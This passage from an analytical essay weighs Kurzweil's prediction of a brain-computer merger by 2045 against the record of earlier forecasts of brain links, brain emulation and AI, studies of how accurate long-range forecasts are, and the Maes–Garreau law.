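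Now suppose that his failed predictions about bodies and nanotechnology had a 10 percent chance of occurring if the method works in general, and 90 percent otherwise. Taking them into account lowers the probability that the method works in general to about 9 percent and raises the probability that it works only for software to 78 percent. Different starting figures would change these results, but the success of AI can't by itself show whether Kurzweil is good at predicting technology in general or only software.

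AI could also speed up the research that a brain link requires. That is a better argument for merger than Kurzweil's record, because it doesn't depend on his skill as a forecaster.

### What should happen in the 2030s

Kurzweil's next predictions will test the merger forecast much better than any he made for 2009 or 2019, but only if people agree beforehand on what would count as success. Otherwise, someone in 2034 could call a popular headset a brain link, much as Kurzweil called a jacket with pockets a wearable computer. The table lists a suggested standard for each prediction.

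| Deadline | What Kurzweil predicts | What should count |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | Nanobots the size of blood cells | Robots that travel through a living animal's capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons |
| End of 2033 | Enough bandwidth to connect the top layer of the neocortex | A person who communicates chosen ideas through an implant much faster than anyone can speak or type |
| End of 2034 | Simple brain-computer interfaces that affect daily life much as smartphones do | Hundreds of millions of healthy users |
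| End of 2039 | Nanobots that connect the neocortex to the cloud | Healthy people who think with a lasting two-way link, placed without surgery |

The 2033 deadline is an interpretation of "the early 2030s". The standard for 2030 is modest because it requires only a demonstration in an animal, though that is well beyond what researchers have shown in mice so far. The standard for 2034 is more demanding, but it follows from the comparison with smartphones, which billions of people use.

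To meet the 2039 deadline, companies would have to begin testing the complete system in people by the end of 2036, even if trials and approval took only three years. Before that, they would need enough animal research to persuade a regulator that the nanobots were safe to test in people. A project still limited to short experiments in mice in 2035 would have almost no chance of meeting the deadline.

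Readers can reasonably allow Kurzweil two extra years on each prediction, as Armstrong did for the 2009 predictions. One missed deadline would not refute a forecast for 2045, since progress could speed up later. But if implants were still only for patients in 2036 and no nanobot had exchanged signals with an animal's neurons, the merger would be far behind his schedule, however capable AI had become. If even a small number of healthy people were using two-way links by then, that would be much stronger evidence for his forecast than the success of his AI prediction.

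## How other forecasts of merger have fared since 1960

Experts were putting dates on a merger decades before Kurzweil did. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked two panels when people would be able to extend their intelligence by linking their brains directly to a computer. The median answers were 2010 and 2020. Both years have passed, and nobody has such a link. Other people's records help show whether Kurzweil's wrong predictions about bodies and brains are particular to him or common in forecasts on the subject.

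### RAND's panels

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe an early use of the Delphi method. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of those who answered were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects from automation to war, each received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14 or 15 replies per round. Between rounds, participants saw a summary of the group's answers, and those who disagreed with the majority could explain why.

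Two of the panels considered "man-machine symbiosis", in which people would extend their intelligence through "direct electromechanical interaction" between brain and computer. This is very close to merger in the strict sense. The automation panel's median forecast was 2010, and the middle half of its answers ran from 1985 to 2600. The science panel's median was 2020, and the middle half of its answers ran from 1990 to "never".

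These ranges were unusually wide even for distant events. On average, the middle half of a panel's answers ran from about two-thirds to five-thirds of the number of years to the median, so a median of 2020 would have a range of roughly 2001 to 2057. Participants usually moved closer together after seeing the group's answers, shrinking the range to about five-eighths of its original width, but on this question they continued to disagree. The organizers suspected that participants were interpreting the question differently.

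The answers to another question show how much interpretation could matter. The automation panel estimated when a machine would "comprehend" standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the third round, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. After Gordon and Helmer explained that the machine only had to answer printed questions, the range narrowed to 1984–2000, with a median of 1990. AI models that could do this arrived only in the 2020s, so the panel was about three decades too early on software as well.

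Calling the 2020 forecast simply wrong would be too harsh, because the median panelist saw only an even chance of a link by that year. By 2010, a few paralyzed people had also moved cursors with BrainGate's implants, which is direct interaction between a brain and a computer. A lenient scorer could count this in the forecast's favor, but the implants restored a lost ability, and the question was about extending intelligence.

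The science panel was much more cautious about education by recording information directly on the brain, giving a median date of 2600. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a 2020 retrospective, notes that Pentagon researchers had by then implanted information in the brains of mice, though nobody had done it in people. Implanting a simple signal in a mouse is still far from teaching a person a subject such as algebra.

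### Kahn and Wiener's two lists

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US research organization, published *The Year 2000* in 1967. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century and 25 they considered less likely. The "very likely" list included practical electronic communication with the brain and stimulation of it. The less likely innovations included connecting the brain to a computer to increase mental capacity, and "true" artificial intelligence.

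They were right to separate the two forecasts. By 2000, surgeons were using deep brain stimulation to treat tremors, but no one had used a computer link to make a healthy person more intelligent. The first forecast was less accurate about communication, since experiments in people with implants that read brain signals had barely begun.

Kahn and Wiener were far too confident about the longer list as a whole. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of its estimates. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that reviewed the book, concludes that they probably expected 90 to 95 percent of the list by 2000, rather than meaning only that most of it was likely by 2100.

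*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the 100 forecasts to be good and timely. The share was about 80 percent for computers and communication and below about 50 percent for every other field. The list included pocket telephones and home computers, but also programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

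### The converging-technologies survey

In the early 2000s, a US program on "converging technologies" promoted combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation asked 26 contributors to the program's reports when 76 applications would arrive and how beneficial they would be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows some results from his *Survey of NBIC Applications* (2005).

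| Application | Median year | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Many people carry a personal AI adviser that understands their emotions | 2025 | 7.0 |
| Fast links between brains and machines transform work, driving, war and art | 2030 | 6.4 |
| Devices connected to the nervous system significantly improve senses, movement and thinking | 2030 | 6.8 |
| Soldiers control weapons and vehicles by thought | 2045 | 4.5 |
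| Nanorobots perform surgery deep inside the body | 2050 | 8.1 |
| Machines are functionally equivalent to the human brain | 2085 | 5.6 |

The contributors expected brain links to transform society 55 years before anyone could build a machine equivalent to the brain. So far, AI has instead advanced ahead of brain links. It can do a great deal of intellectual work, while people with brain implants are still patients in small trials. The forecast of a personal AI adviser has largely come true, although the adviser is a phone app and how well it understands emotions is debatable. The group also expected human bodies to be more durable and more resistant to aging by the same year, but no comparable transformation has occurred.

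AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* notes that few participants worked in AI, which may explain the late date for brain-equivalent machines. They had also contributed to reports promoting these technologies, so they were probably more optimistic about brain links than a typical neuroscientist.

Their answers date the use of brain links to control cars and secure military superiority to 2030, but soldiers' control of vehicles by thought to 2045. The later item is somewhat more demanding, because it includes acting on commands before a soldier has fully formed them. Still, a 15-year difference between such similar applications suggests that neither date came from a careful estimate of the work involved. The 2030 date is four years away, and meeting it would require brain links to move suddenly from medical trials to factories and highways.

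### Five individual forecasters

Individuals have often made bolder forecasts than these groups. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described how a robot surgeon might move a mind into a computer. The robot would simulate a thin layer of brain tissue, let the patient check that the simulation felt right, remove the layer, and repeat until the skull was empty. No one has come close to performing this surgery. Moravec's clearest dates were for hardware. He calculated that matching a brain would take ten trillion operations a second, and he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. Virginia Tech built one in 2003 for about half that price.

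In 2002 Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, had surgeons put 100 electrodes into a nerve in his left arm. From New York he used the nerve's signals to move a robotic hand in England, and he exchanged simple pulses with his wife, who also had electrodes in her arm. He argued that people would eventually communicate by thought and that those who refused enhancement would become a subspecies. In 2013, researchers at the University of Washington detected one man's intention to move and triggered a magnetic pulse over another man's brain, which made the second man's hand press a key. This was a limited form of brain-to-brain communication that conveyed a single command. Warwick's larger forecast is too open-ended to score.

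Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland, told a TED conference in July 2009 that scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years. By 2015 his group had simulated about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, roughly one for every 2.8 million neurons in a human brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped found, spent hundreds of millions of euros and ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. The project produced useful brain atlases and software, but the forecast failed despite far more funding than most predictions of this kind attract.

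Dmitry Itskov, a Russian businessman, founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 to move human personalities into artificial bodies. It planned to build a robot body controlled through a brain-computer interface by 2020 and one that could keep a transplanted human brain alive by 2025. An artificial brain would follow by 2035 and a body made of light by 2045. Paralyzed people have controlled robotic arms with brain implants, which meets part of the 2020 milestone, but no one has built the body planned for 2025.

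Musk's near-term forecasts have been too early by years rather than decades. In July 2019 he said he hoped Neuralink would have its device in a human patient by the end of 2020. The first operation took place in January 2024, four and a half years after the forecast instead of about one and a half. That forecast was only for a first patient, a much easier goal than the million augmented people he later guessed there would be by 2030.

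Brain implants normally develop slowly. According to Columbia Engineering's *Brains and machines*, Wired reported excitedly on BrainGate in 2005, but Cyberkinetics, the company that tried to commercialize it, failed. NeuroPace, whose implant detects epileptic seizures and responds with electrical pulses, needed 20 years to develop its technology and get it approved. It then expected to implant about 500 people in a year. NeuroPace's device is a success and sends signals in both directions, but patients don't use it to think.

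The table brings together forecasts with a deadline that has passed, including those that came true.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial organs are common (RAND) | 1964 | 1984 | Partly true; pacemakers were common, but artificial hearts were experimental |
| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests (RAND) | 1964 | 1990 | About three decades late |
| A brain-computer link extends human intelligence (RAND) | 1964 | 2010 or 2020 | Has not happened |
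| Electronic stimulation of the brain is in practical use (Kahn and Wiener) | 1967 | 2000 | True, for patients |
| A $10 million computer matches the brain's speed (Moravec) | 1988 | 2010 | True, on his estimate of that speed |
| Many people carry an AI adviser (Bainbridge) | 2005 | 2025 | Largely true |
| Scientists simulate a human brain (Markram) | 2009 | 2019 | False |
| A person controls a robot body through a brain link (Itskov) | 2012 | 2020 | Partly true, in experiments |
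| A human brain lives in a robot body (Itskov) | 2012 | 2025 | False |
| Neuralink has its first human patient (Musk) | 2019 | 2020 | Three years late |

The forecasts that came true were about computing and treatments for patients. Every forecast that required copying a brain, transplanting one or using a link to make people more intelligent has failed so far.

### How often long-range forecasts come true

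A short, hand-picked list of forecasts can't show how often such forecasts come true. Studies of larger collections are more useful, but few cover long-range forecasts. How far ahead people can forecast depends a great deal on the subject. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) cites a suggested limit of about five years for useful geopolitical forecasts, but notes that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, predicted progress in semiconductors well for nearly 50 years.

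In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) review the earlier studies. In one of these, Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30 percent of the predicted waiting time. For a forecast made in 2005 about 2045, that would allow any year from 2033 to 2057. Even with this margin, only 14 percent of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39 percent of shorter-range ones.

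Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. This is a problem for Kurzweil's forecast because his measured trend covers computing but not the brain link.

Some long-range studies give better results. In 1981, researchers sorted 18 scenarios about mental health care into nine that they predicted would occur within 30 years and nine that they predicted would not. They were right about 13, or 72 percent. But someone flipping a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about one time in 20, and predicting that a specific change won't happen is often easier than predicting that it will.

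Kott and Perconti's own results are more encouraging. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from works published in the 1990s, including a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army made 637 assessments of these forecasts. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, and those about gathering and processing information did significantly better than those about physical effects, such as weapons.

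The score is high partly because a technology only had to exist as a tested system, a commercial product or an experimental deployment in any technologically developed country. That standard is reasonable for an army that wants to know what it could buy or build. But by the same standard, a forecast that people would control computers with brain implants by 2020 would be entirely true, even though only a small number of patients had used one by then. A forecast about how most people will live has to meet a much higher standard.

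Albright's panel and the Army scientists studied very different collections of forecasts, and both found that people predict information technology better than physical technology. The evidence is weaker that forecasts about the body do worse than other physical forecasts. RAND's experts also expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, and the executives who in 2015 expected an implantable phone within a decade were wrong about driverless cars too. The body may still be especially hard to predict, because a device has to work safely inside it for years, but these studies don't isolate that effect.

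A brain link depends on both software and physical work. The decoder is software, and AI will probably improve it quickly. The electrodes, the surgery and the evidence of long-term safety require physical work, and the link can't arrive until all three are ready.

### Do people predict what they hope to live to see?

A common explanation for optimistic dates is that forecasters want to be alive when the technology arrives. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, proposed this as a law in 2007 and named it after the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the Maes–Garreau law, favorable predictions about future technology mostly fall just before the end of the forecaster's lifetime.

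Maes looked at people who publicly predicted that they would be able to upload their minds, and compared each person's predicted date with the year the person would turn 70. The two matched in every case. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that no one kept the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how closely the dates matched. Kelly searched for predictions of the Singularity himself and found only that many people expected it within their lifetimes.

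Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Their database held 95 predictions of its arrival, and they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is about the share expected if the predictions were spread evenly over 50 years, so there is no sign that they cluster around that date.

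AI Impacts also tested the law by comparing forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old would expect a much longer wait than a 60-year-old, and age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. In a later version of the same database, the correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

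Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. A date in that range is close enough to make the subject seem urgent, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but this was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert, and Kurzweil and Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by profession. About 54 percent of those from AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent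 from futurists, 27 percent from other AI researchers and 13 percent from everyone else. The samples are small, but the tendency to predict 10 to 25 years ahead seems strongest among people whose work centers on AGI or forecasting.

Armstrong and Sotala also explain why expertise may help so little. Experts judge best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts a merger in 2045 gets no such feedback for decades. They add that the timing of steady work is easier to predict than that of a new insight, which is why mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved. A merger needs both. Adding electrodes is mostly steady work, but learning how to write an idea into the neocortex probably requires an insight, which AI could bring sooner than past experience suggests.

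These tests used predictions about AI, so none of them settles Maes's original claim. AI Impacts notes that uploading or a Singularity might save a person from death, whereas human-level AI would not, so wishful thinking could affect those predictions more. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, well past a normal lifespan. He now predicts that medicine will be adding more than a year of life every year by 2029. That date fits the law better, since he will be 81 then.

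Group surveys don't show the pattern. Someone who was 45 when RAND's science panel answered would have been 101 in 2020, and the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 put the first human brain emulation around 2125, when almost all of them will be dead. If hope leads to earlier dates, it probably does so mainly among people who campaign for the technology or plan to use it themselves. Even then, a hopeful forecaster can be right, so the motive is a reason to examine the argument for a date rather than dismiss it.
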